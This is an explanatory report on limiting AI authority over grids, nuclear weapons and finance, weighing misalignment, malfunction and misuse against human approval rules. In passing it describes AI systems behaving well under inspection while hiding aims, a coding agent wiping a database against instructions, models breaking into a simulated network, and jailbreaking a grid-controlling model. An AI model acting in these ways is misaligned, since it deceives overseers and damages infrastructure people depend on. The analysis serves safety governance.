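# Limiting AI authority over weapons, critical infrastructure and finance

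## Authority, access and three pathways to catastrophe

Limiting the authority of AI means reserving certain decisions for people, however capable AI systems become. Suppose that measurements in a power grid's control room show a high-voltage line carrying too much current. One AI system recommends that the operator trip the line, which means opening the circuit breakers at its ends to stop the current. Another AI system sends the command to the breakers itself. Both may run the same model on the same measurements and reach the same conclusion. If that conclusion is wrong, the operator may still reject the first system's recommendation, but the second system has already taken a healthy line out of service. The power on that line shifts at once to neighbouring lines, which may also trip if they overload.

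The same contrast appears in other fields. A military system can propose a target or release a weapon, and a trading program can suggest an order or place it.

Grid companies describe AI mostly as an advisory tool. PJM runs the high-voltage grid across much of the eastern United States. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), says AI could help with jobs such as outage planning, forecasting, checks on ageing transformers and operator training. Khan rules out "autonomous operation of the grid" and calls the operator's discretion "more important than ever". *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes similar uses at utilities, such as deciding which equipment to maintain first and predicting demand. But the tools are moving closer to live operations. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*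 (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is now paying for AI that helps to manage the grid and supports operators in real time.

Protective relays, which detect short circuits and open the breakers, have worked automatically for about a century. They act in a fraction of a second without human involvement, because no person could react in time, and there is no sensible case for giving the job back to people. But a relay follows a rule that an engineer can write down and test, whereas a large AI model's response to an unfamiliar situation is much harder to predict.

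### Capability, access, permission and authority

Arguments about AI control often run together several things that can vary separately.

| Term | Meaning | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do, given the means | The model can work out which line to trip |
| Access | The practical ability to reach and operate a system, whether or not anyone granted it | The model's computer has a working network route to the breakers |
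| Permission | A specific authorisation that lets an AI system use a tool, account or control | The model's account may read line measurements but may not send commands |
| Authority | The standing right of a system or person to make a decision take effect without further approval | Company rules let the model trip a line without asking an operator |

An intruder with a stolen password has access without authority, and so does an AI system whose account still has privileges that an engineer needed during installation and forgot to cancel. An operator whose control link is down has the authority to open a breaker but not the access. Organisations use computer permissions to enforce their decisions about authority. If the permissions are looser than those decisions, an AI system authorised only to give advice can end up with the access to control equipment.

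Capability is the hardest of these for a utility, a bank or an army to influence, since it mostly depends on what AI developers build. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) builds on this point by distinguishing "capability-modifying" measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, from "adaptation", which takes existing capabilities as given and reduces the harm they cause. One kind of adaptation limits an AI system's access to the resources it would need, or to actuators, the devices that turn a command into a physical action, such as a motor that opens a breaker.

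Bernardi and colleagues base their case for adaptation on how capability spreads. Training a model to a given level keeps getting cheaper, so more organisations can do it. Some will release models without safeguards, and users can remove the safeguards from other models. A utility cannot prevent this, but it can choose what to connect to its breakers. The argument seems sound, but it shows only that measures of this kind are needed, not how well any one of them works. Bernardi and colleagues say that they do not judge the merits of their examples. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses similar terms, calling what a system can reach its "affordances" and what it may do there its "permissions".

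### Misalignment, malfunction and misuse

An AI system with the authority to trip lines could black out a city in at least three ways.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, developers might train a system that controls a power grid to keep the number of overload alarms low, and it might learn to disconnect whole districts before their lines can trigger an alarm.

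A malfunction occurs when an AI system fails because of an error, bad data or an unforeseen interaction, without pursuing any goal that conflicts with its operators' goals. For example, a broken sensor reports twice the true current, and the system disconnects a power line that was working normally.

Misuse means that a person, either an outsider or an insider with legitimate powers, deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For instance, a disgruntled engineer could log in under their own name and instruct the system to trip the power lines that supply a hospital.

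Customers who lose power could not tell these cases apart, and investigators might need weeks to do so, but the cases need different fixes. A second sensor would have caught the false reading, but it would not have corrected the badly chosen training target, because every measurement in that case was accurate. Better training would not reduce the engineer's powers. Misalignment also differs from ordinary faults in that a capable system with an unintended aim might behave well to pass an inspection and differently afterwards.

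A single incident can involve more than one pathway. If an attacker feeds false measurements to a well-built system, the attack is misuse, but the false trip it causes looks like a malfunction.

Other writers divide these risks differently. Bernardi and colleagues contrast misuse only with "accident", which covers both an unintended aim and a broken sensor. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four categories. Its "malicious use" is misuse, its "rogue AIs" correspond to misalignment, and its "organizational risks", which include accidents like Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster, overlap with malfunction. The fourth is an "AI race", in which competition drives companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them. A race does not itself trip a power line, but it makes people more likely to give a system control of the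 breakers before they have checked it, which raises the odds of all the failures described above.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and military planners describe a person's place in an automated process in terms of a loop in which the system takes in information, selects an action, carries it out and takes in the results. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. For example, an operator reads a recommendation to open a breaker and decides whether to click. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it before the action takes effect, as with a protective relay.

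How much an operator on the loop can do depends on how much time they have. If the software gives thirty seconds' warning before tripping a line, the operator can check the neighbouring lines and cancel. If the breaker opens a tenth of a second after the command, the operator can only deal with the consequences, and the term "on the loop" overstates their control. Requiring approval in advance avoids this problem, but each decision then has to wait for a person, who may be busy, tired or wrong, and some faults spread faster than anyone can read a request for approval.

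These labels apply to individual decisions, not whole systems. The same AI system might update a demand forecast without supervision, shift power between batteries while an operator monitors it, and need human approval before it disconnects a line. Saying that a system keeps "a human in the loop" therefore means little without specifying which decisions the human approves.

Even an AI system that has no authority and only advises needs limits, because people act on its advice. When a utility lets a model rank its transformers for inspection, those near the bottom of the list go uninspected, though no engineer decided to neglect them. An operator who chooses among three options on a screen cannot choose a fourth that the software left out. Such advice can also be difficult to check afterwards. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could trace which information an AI system had used, which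 steps it had taken and why.

When an AI system advises and a person decides, the arrangement can fail through automation bias or nominal oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and to miss what it does not flag. Oversight is nominal when a person formally approves decisions but has no real chance of catching a wrong one because they lack the time, the information or the standing to refuse. The AI system then has, in practice, the authority that the rules give to the person.

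An organisation can come to rely on AI decision-makers without anyone choosing that outcome. Bernardi and colleagues describe how this may happen through ordinary comparisons of costs and benefits, each of which favours a little more automation. They add that as the work of AI systems becomes harder for people to supervise unaided, institutions may turn to other AI systems to audit it. Many of these steps could be right individually. An AI system may well decide better than people on average and still occasionally make a far worse decision than any person would, so its average performance is a poor guide in fields where one decision can be catastrophic.

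### What AI agents can do in late 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, using tools and accounts. It is useless without permissions, so anyone who deploys one has to decide what it may access. Such questions of authority hardly arise for a chatbot that only answers questions.

The most widely quoted measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, from the American evaluation organisation METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR has people and agents attempt the same tasks, fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time people needed, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. In March 2025 the figure for the best models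 was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

A 27-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people 27 hours, not that it can run unattended for that long. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and success criteria, and the human times come from skilled people who are new to the project rather than staff who know it well. A 50% success rate would be far too low for an agent that can open circuit breakers. METR gives no figure for 99% success because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The trend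 is strong evidence that agents can take on long technical jobs, but only weak evidence about how often they would make a rare, serious mistake in a control room.

Progress is also uneven. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays these findings from MIT Technology Review. Both tests concern research rather than operations. Still, models lag on work whose answers no one can check at the time, and many of the decisions that people might want to withhold from AI are of this kind, such as whether an odd radar track is an attack.

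Recent cybersecurity tests bear more directly on access. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so the result does not show that the same models would get into a well-defended utility. Still, progress has been fast, since a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April. An organisation that labels an AI system "advisory only", and enforces this by not giving it a password, is relying on a barrier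 that the best models are learning to get through.

### Risk factors and safeguards that work across pathways

The idea that one safeguard can protect against several kinds of danger already appears in writing on existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through an unrecoverable collapse or tyranny. Much of that literature considers direct risks, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI, one at a time. Ord adds a different kind of question, borrowed from public health. Researchers who study the global burden of disease divide ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart disease, but they also ask how much ill health of all these kinds would disappear if nobody smoked.

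Ord calls anything that raises the probability of existential catastrophe in this indirect way a risk factor, and anything that lowers it a security factor. To measure a risk factor, one compares the total risk as things stand with the total risk if the factor were absent. Ord's main example is war between great powers. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and thinks that removing the prospect of such a war might remove as much as a tenth of it. A tenth of one in six is one in sixty, or about 1.7 percentage points, which on Ord's estimates is more than all natural risks contribute together. The numbers are one philosopher's judgement. The way of counting does not depend on them. (Ord's similar-sounding term "existential security" means something else: a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low, as the Effective Altruism Forum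 post *what is existential security* explains.)

A cross-pathway safeguard, which lowers risk along several pathways at once (here misalignment, malfunction and misuse), applies the same thinking to catastrophes that need not be existential. A weeks-long regional blackout, for example, would kill many people but leave humanity's long-term prospects intact. In these terms, the AI race that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is a risk factor, and a limit on AI authority is a candidate security factor. The badly trained system, the broken sensor and the disgruntled engineer all did their damage through a command that the AI system sent to a breaker without anyone else's approval.

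Whether the candidate qualifies depends on the total risk, including any that the limit itself creates. Suppose a utility requires an operator to approve every trip. The rule may stop some wrong trips of each kind, but it will also delay some right ones. If a real overload spreads to the next line before the operator approves the trip, the resulting blackout counts against the rule.

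## What a limit on authority can do against each pathway

The central argument for limiting AI authority is that a single rule, requiring a person's approval, might work against all three pathways without anyone having to predict which one will occur. This argument is much stronger for some pathways than for others.

### The Loss of Control Playbook

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the fullest version of the argument in November 2025. Its *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, deals with situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and governments for detailed explanations of how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty of the scenarios they found met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. They could put a price on the damage for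 12 of these, using either published estimates for similar disasters or their own rough calculations.

They then plotted the 12 scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and priced them at between $30 billion and $550 trillion. Eight scenarios, including blackouts, engineered pandemics and a war, are classed as "bounded" loss of control, which people could contain at great cost. The other four end in human extinction and are classed as "strict" loss of control. Anything below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from an American government risk assessment, is classed as "deviation", such as when a coding agent wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing.

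The graph holds less information than its two axes suggest. Stix and colleagues used one price to set both the severity and the persistence of each scenario, so every scenario lies on a single diagonal line, and the graph can't show a disaster that is severe but brief. They also give no probabilities. The graph is best read as a survey of what writers on AI have worried about.

To prevent such disasters, the *Playbook* focuses on a model's surroundings, which whoever deploys it can change now. Stix and colleagues think it would be ideal to measure a model's capabilities and propensities (what it tends to do) and hold back dangerous models, but that this is not yet practical. Researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI system would need to escape control, including whether it would have to be able to copy itself. They also have not agreed on the level at which any capability becomes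 dangerous, or on how to judge the combined danger of several moderate ones.

It offers three levers:

- Deployment context means the place and the job taken together. A model that transcribes old documents in a military archive is far less dangerous than one in a targeting system, though both work for the same army.
- Affordances, such as an email server or a cloud account, correspond roughly to access.
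- Permissions narrow the use of those affordances. A system might be able to read a social media site, for example, but not to post there.

For each affordance, the deployer should ask whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible, and should keep permissions to the minimum the task requires. Stix and colleagues would reject a few deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the risk from a system with worrying capabilities depends heavily on where and how people deploy it.

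The last part of the *Playbook* explains why these levers should work against more than one pathway. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military pressure to give AI systems ever broader powers, until some system has, or could get for itself, everything it needs to cause a disaster. They call this a "state of vulnerability". Misalignment could then trigger a disaster, but so could a "pure malfunction", a fault with no contrary aim behind it. Their example is a rare string of text that led some early OpenAI models to explain the word "distribute" when users asked what the string meant. That was harmless in a chat window, but an equally unforeseen fault could do real damage in a control room. Solving the alignment problem would therefore not make it safe to give AI systems such broad powers.

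Stix and colleagues also argue that most futures with such a vulnerability end in loss of control sooner or later. This step is weaker, because being unable to rule out a fault does not mean that one will happen soon. A chance of one in a thousand per year adds up to about 10% over a century, which leaves time to lower it. Their more modest point holds: misalignment and malfunction both need the vulnerability to cause loss of control, so removing it helps against both. The argument barely covers misuse, which appears mainly in footnotes as one way a malfunction might come about. Whether the same limit also works against misuse is a separate question.

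### What the limit blocks, slows and leaves alone

If the misaligned grid controller that learned to disconnect whole districts before their lines could set off an alarm can only recommend actions, an operator sees a bizarre proposal and rejects it. The limit only slows a system that works through many small recommendations that each look sensible. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) identifies this kind of gap by applying safety-engineering methods to a typical AI company's coding agent, using public documents. Reviewers check each change to the code, but the published safety frameworks don't name anyone who monitors the combined effect of the changes. The limit also does little against a system capable enough to break into the controls or persuade an operator.

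A limit on authority works best against malfunction, because a faulty system does not try to get around it. But if the operator sees only a broken sensor's reading and has no second reading to compare it with, they will probably approve the false trip, and the limit will only have delayed it briefly.

Approval also guards against only some kinds of error. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which describes any system as a controller that sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it when the process needs it, gives it needlessly, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. Requiring a person's approval mainly stops needless commands. It makes late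 commands more likely, and it does not supply missing ones, so if the AI system never notices an overload, the person has nothing to approve.

The limit is weakest against misuse. It can stop an outsider who hijacks an AI system hoping to use its powers, or an insider who has no right to approve the action. It can't stop an insider who has that right, because they can approve the action themselves.

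A limit on AI authority does not affect misuse in which no institution delegates a decision to AI. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces how AI could contribute to such an attack with chemical or biological weapons: a malicious person gets help from a capable model, makes the weapon and releases it. That person needs the model's knowledge, and a utility or an army cannot block access to it by guarding its own controls. Against deliberate harm, Chin instead lists measures such as identity checks on customers and stronger security for the models. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue more generally that people can do severe harm with AI that has little autonomy, and that blocking an essential step on one pathway is little evidence about overall risk until someone has examined the other pathways.

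### A calculation with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows how these differences combine. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that over some long period, with no limit in place, ten events would each end in catastrophe: four from misalignment, three from malfunction and three from misuse. Only some of them depend on authority that people have delegated to an AI system, and the limit stops only some of those. For each pathway,

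catastrophes avoided = initiating events × share that needs delegated authority × share of those that the limit stops.

| Pathway | Initiating events | Share that needs delegated authority | Share of those stopped | Avoided | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Malfunction | 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Misuse | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 2.64 |
| Total | 10 | | | 3.85 | 6.15 |

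The limit reduces the expected number of catastrophes from 10 to 6.15. About half of the reduction comes from preventing catastrophes caused by malfunction, and less than a tenth from preventing those caused by misuse. Even a limit that stopped every event that needs delegated authority would leave an expected 4.4 catastrophes.

Now suppose that oversight is nominal, so operators still click "approve" but catch only a tenth of the dangerous commands on every pathway. The limit then avoids 0.56 catastrophes, and 9.44 remain. If waiting for approval also causes one additional catastrophe, because an operator reacts too late to a real emergency, the total is 7.15 with working oversight and 10.44 with nominal oversight, compared with 10 if there were no limit.

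Real numbers are not available for the risk of loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues explain that analysts can estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks because they have a standard list of the steps in an attack and decades of records. For loss of control, they have no such list and no past catastrophe to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to take their place. The arithmetic can still show which assumptions matter most, and here that is the quality of the oversight.

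### One weak point for every pathway

The limit helps on all three pathways because misaligned, faulty and hijacked commands all need the same person's approval. If that person approves everything, the limit stops none of them. Separate safeguards for each pathway would seldom all fail at the same time. In the invented example, a 50% chance that oversight works gives an expected 7.8 catastrophes whether oversight fails on all the pathways together or on each separately. But when every pathway depends on one operator, a society gets either nearly all of the protection or almost none, and it may not find out which until something goes wrong.

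Oversight tends to weaken before anyone notices. Barrett and colleagues draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's finding that controls often decay over years as organisations grow complacent and operators' understanding of the system goes out of date. A chance event then exposes several weaknesses at once. A long run without accidents can speed up the decay, because managers may take it as proof that the precautions were unnecessary. Even when staff see that they ought to shut an AI system down, they may not do it, because the service or the company's revenue depends on it.

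Carlucci and colleagues found related weaknesses in the documents AI companies publish. These documents name someone who may widen an AI system's deployment but nobody with the matching power to narrow it. Monitoring can lag 30 minutes behind an agent that acts much faster than that. Companies may have better arrangements that they do not disclose.

*SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, recommends that organisations design human control deliberately and keep exercising it, since a formal power to override is little evidence that people can use it. For irreversible actions, it recommends that AI authority be "limited, observable, reversible" by default, with people able to take over. It also calls for drills in which staff run the plant with parts of the system not working. An operator who has never worked without the AI system is unlikely to manage without it in an emergency.

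### RAND's study of extinction

Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe, and limits on authority seem to work differently against it. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try.

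The report considered three ways AI might bring about the use of nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might make AI part of the decision chain, AI might deceive leaders with false messages or sensor data, or it might take control of the weapons without authorisation. The report found "no plausible way" for any of these to cause extinction. Vermeer argues that even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and widely scattered.

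The team was less reassuring about its other scenarios. It could not rule out human extinction from a pathogen, although one that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and an AI system would have to hunt down communities that had isolated themselves. It also judged that a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, though it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in producing them.

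The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and the means to keep going without human maintenance. On this account, denying AI control of the physical systems would alone be enough to prevent extinction. That is easier to arrange for missiles, which a few governments own, than for laboratories and chemical plants all over the world. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. If so, preventing malfunctions, which is what the limit does best, would not help prevent extinction. The limit could still prevent an accidental nuclear war, which Vermeer calls "cataclysmic" even though some people would survive.

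In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory replies that taking control of people requires far less than killing them all. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The group argues that an AI system that had taken control in this way could later cause extinction by any means and at any speed. It also notes that RAND's full report treats deception of leaders and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks, even if they fall short of extinction.

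The group is right that studying only extinction misses much of the danger. But the Dutch were also facing an army that had invaded four days earlier. An AI system would need some comparable means of force, and a limit on authority is meant to keep weapons and infrastructure out of its control.

Other RAND researchers examined six ways AI might cause a major war and thought none was likely to do so directly. One of their reasons was that people oversee the decisions, so their conclusion depends partly on keeping the limit on AI authority in place.

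### Objections

Keeping decisions in human hands does not stop a human who wants to cause harm. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* raises this objection in its title and argues that governments have good reasons of their own not to give launch decisions to machines. There is no data from real nuclear wars to train such a system on, and an enemy could feed it manipulated information. If that is right, a ban on AI launch authority forbids something few governments would do anyway, and the people who might start a nuclear war can still order a launch.

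A limit on AI authority leaves power with people, so it protects against a malicious official only if a dangerous action also needs someone else's consent. An official who wants to commit a large crime usually needs many others to carry out the orders, and some of them may refuse or tell someone. The limit still helps preserve this obstacle, because an AI system with authority to act could take their place. However, the AI system might also refuse. Barrett and colleagues describe a system that disobeys a command because it recognises that obeying would endanger the plant. An organisation that demands obedience in every case gives up that protection.

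Another objection is that a very capable AI system would not need anyone to grant it authority. Stix and colleagues concede that future systems may get around the limits or persuade people to loosen them. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* still listed access to real-world systems among the things AI would have to get much better at before it could cause humanity to lose control. The British tests in which OpenAI models compromised a hardened company network suggest that AI is quickly getting better at this.

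This objection weakens the case for limits as a protection against misalignment, but not against malfunction, because a malfunctioning system is not trying to get around the limit. A limit can still help against misalignment, since a system without authority must first steal a password or deceive an operator, and either may leave traces that someone notices in time. A system that already has authority can do the same damage with a command that looks routine.

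The objection that limits have drawbacks of their own is harder to answer in general terms. If a slow approval leads to a blackout, patients who depend on electrical equipment at home may die. Vermeer similarly rejects stopping AI development altogether because people care a great deal about its benefits. Stix and colleagues accept that their limits make AI systems less useful, and expect growing pressure to relax those limits as the systems improve.

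Narrower limits can preserve more of an AI system's usefulness. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) proposes starting with multiple-choice tests in which the wrong answers describe harmful actions, identifying what a system would need to carry out each action, and removing only that. In the paper's example, withdrawing two permissions prevents the system from overclassifying information or taking an action that might leak secrets to someone without clearance, while still allowing it to take the correct action.

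Limiting an AI system's permissions works when the useful action and the harmful one need different permissions. On the power grid, they often need the same one. The command that opens a breaker to save an overloaded line can also black out a district, so a utility cannot prevent the harmful use without losing the useful one. It has to judge how often the AI system would be right, how bad its mistakes could be, and whether anyone could reverse them in time.

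## Choosing which decisions AI should not make

The first practical step in limiting an AI system's authority is to list the decisions that people and machines already make where the system will work, and to sort them one at a time.

"Critical infrastructure" is too broad a category for choosing which decisions AI should not make, because it includes decisions with very different consequences. In one grid control room, staff and computers forecast tomorrow's demand, schedule repair crews, tell generators to raise their output and, in an emergency, cut power to part of a city to prevent a wider blackout. A poor forecast costs some money, and someone can correct it an hour later. Cutting power to a district can kill a patient on a home ventilator, which restoring the power does not undo. Banning AI from all critical infrastructure would rule out using it for forecasts, but allowing it throughout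 may also let it cut power to the district.

The list needs an entry for each action that changes something outside the software, together with the circumstances in which someone takes it. The command to open a power line's breakers is the same for a short circuit, slow overheating and planned maintenance, but these are three separate decisions because the time available is a fraction of a second for a short circuit, some minutes for overheating and several days for maintenance. Some entries are easy to forget, such as silencing an alarm or changing the current at which a relay trips. An AI system that is allowed to change the relay's settings can use them to open a breaker that it is not allowed to open directly.

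### Five tests

*Can anyone undo the result?* Most commands have an opposite, but the opposite helps only if someone gives it in time. A mistake is reversible in practice when

time to notice it + time to correct it < time until lasting harm.

Suppose an operator would notice within two minutes that a power line had been disconnected by mistake, and could reconnect it in three. If the neighbouring lines can carry the extra current for ten minutes, the mistake does no lasting harm. On a hot afternoon, when those lines are near capacity, they might trip after one minute. Whether the same decision passes this test can therefore change within a day.

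*How far can the harm spread?* The estimate should cover the most damage a system could do before somebody stops it, which may be far more than one typical action would cause. An AI system that switches on one air conditioner at the wrong moment does no harm. If it switches on a million at once, each drawing one kilowatt, demand jumps by a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

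One test is whether a person has enough time to read the situation, check it and respond before the decision is due. Some deadlines are set by physics, as with a short circuit, but others come from competition. A trading firm, for example, may need to act within a millisecond only because its rivals do. A regulator can lengthen that kind of deadline for everyone.

*Can a person judge the decision with the information available?* According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a human in the loop is a meaningful check only if that human can exercise judgment. An operator who sees only the AI system's summary can do little except agree with it. Volume also limits a person's judgment, since someone who can judge one payment well cannot judge thousands a day.

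*Is there a safe default if nobody acts?* If waiting is harmless, requiring a person's approval has little downside, and an absent or confused operator does no damage. Engineers can sometimes build a safe default where none exists. Some trains, for example, brake automatically when the driver lets go of a handle.

Adding the five answers into a score would be a mistake, because a good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. People should make a decision when a mistake would be irreversible and widespread and waiting is fairly safe. When waiting is harmful and people are too slow, a machine has to decide. The worst combination is a decision that is irreversible, far-reaching and too fast for a person, with no safe default. There is no good way to assign such a decision, so the designers should change the system until one of the answers improves. A delay before an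 action takes effect makes it easier to undo, a cap limits how far the harm can spread, and a second sensor gives the operator something to check.

### Four decisions

| Test | Authorising a nuclear launch | Disconnecting a short-circuited transmission line | Halting a stock market | Sending a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Usually, by closing the breakers | Yes, by reopening, though some traders will have lost money | Sometimes, if someone notices quickly |
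| How far can harm spread? | Worldwide | To neighbouring lines, occasionally a region | To everyone trading there and to linked markets | As far as the amount allows |
| How fast must it come? | Possibly within minutes | Within a fraction of a second | Within seconds in a sudden crash | Usually within hours or days |
| Can a person judge it? | Only partly, from uncertain warnings | Not in time | Better after the halt than during the crash | Yes, but not thousands a day |
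| Is there a safe default? | Not launching is far safer than launching by mistake | No, the fault damages equipment | No, the crash may continue | Usually, paying later |
| Allocation | Human only | Machine only | Machine with human recall | Machine within a cap |

The launch decision goes to people even though they may judge it badly. A leader might have a few minutes and a radar warning that could be false, but an AI system would have to rely on the same warning. Waiting is dangerous if the attack is real, but nobody can undo a mistaken launch, and a country whose weapons can survive the attack may still respond afterwards.

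Labeling a decision "machine only" does not mean that an AI system should make it. Protective relays already handle short circuits predictably, so a utility has good reason to leave that decision to them rather than to a large AI model or an operator. If a line is only overheating slowly, there may be time for the AI system to recommend disconnecting it and for an operator to check the recommendation.

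In a market halt, a program stops trading when prices fall past a set limit, and officials then decide whether to reopen. This works because a mistaken halt usually does less damage than a late one. The exchange also needs a rule for disagreements, such as when officials want to reopen but the program would stop trading again.

A payment cap has to cover the total as well as each payment. An AI agent limited to $200 per payment can still lose $200,000 in an hour if it makes a thousand payments. A person approves any payment that would exceed the cap.

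The same sorting of decisions applies whether a mistake would come from misalignment, malfunction or misuse, except that a "human only" decision needs a second human to guard against a malicious insider.

### Annex III of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk. The infrastructure entry covers AI systems intended as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act allows these systems but requires their developers to meet requirements that include managing risks and, under Article 14, providing for human oversight.

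Those requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Standards bodies had published only one standard by October 2026 and were still working on the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that most systems already in use by December 2027 will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030. A private utility that installs an AI controller now could therefore run it for years without having to meet the requirements.

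The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) require a safety component under this entry to protect the infrastructure directly against physical harm. A system that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown is therefore high-risk, but one that forecasts demand is not, nor is one that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance while separate safety systems keep working. The draft thus separates serious from trivial uses within the same control room. It also takes account of whether a backup could prevent the harm, which resembles the test for a safe default.

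Some of the Commission's exclusions are hard to defend. It leaves out a system that warns the control room of coming outages, reasoning that a false warning does not itself cause an outage. This overlooks missed warnings, which are dangerous once operators rely on the system. The Commission also leaves out a system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, even though it accepts that a fault could affect grid stability and lead to "malfunctioning in electricity supply".

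The infrastructure entry also does not cover oil, hydrogen or the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations. Under the draft, it applies only to operators that a national government has designated as critical, so the same AI system could be high-risk at one water company and not at another. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and Annex III's financial entries cover credit scores and life and health insurance but not trading or payments. The infrastructure entry can therefore cover only one of the four decisions in the table, the disconnection of a line.

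It is less clear whether an AI system that controls generators purely to save fuel counts as a safety component. The draft guidelines exclude systems that only optimise performance. But the amended Act's definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, and a fault in a system that directly controls generators could well do so.

The more basic limitation is that Annex III classifies AI systems by purpose, with little regard for how much authority they have. The Commission says that developers cannot avoid the high-risk label just by adding a human to the process, and it plans to judge linked AI agents by what they do together. Both measures close obvious loopholes. However, a system that recommends a shutdown can get the same label as one that carries it out, so an operator cannot use Annex III to decide which of the two to allow.

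### The red lines from the Athens Roundtable

Some proposals from the Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI governance held in London on 4 December 2025, are specifically about limiting AI's authority. In a closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed "red lines", meaning things that AI should never do or that nobody should do with it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the ideas that attracted notable support, though not full consensus.

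One proposal would bar advanced AI models from having direct access to, or executive control over, critical infrastructure and large-scale financial services. AI could recommend actions in these areas but could not carry them out without human intervention. Another proposal would prohibit any AI system capable of triggering a nuclear launch by itself.

Participants argued for the infrastructure limit because they worried about two risks. The first is that an attacker could take over a power grid by "jailbreaking" the language model that controls it, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. No safeguard stops every such attempt. The second is that a model might pursue hidden aims of its own without its operators noticing. Taking away the model's direct control would help in both cases.

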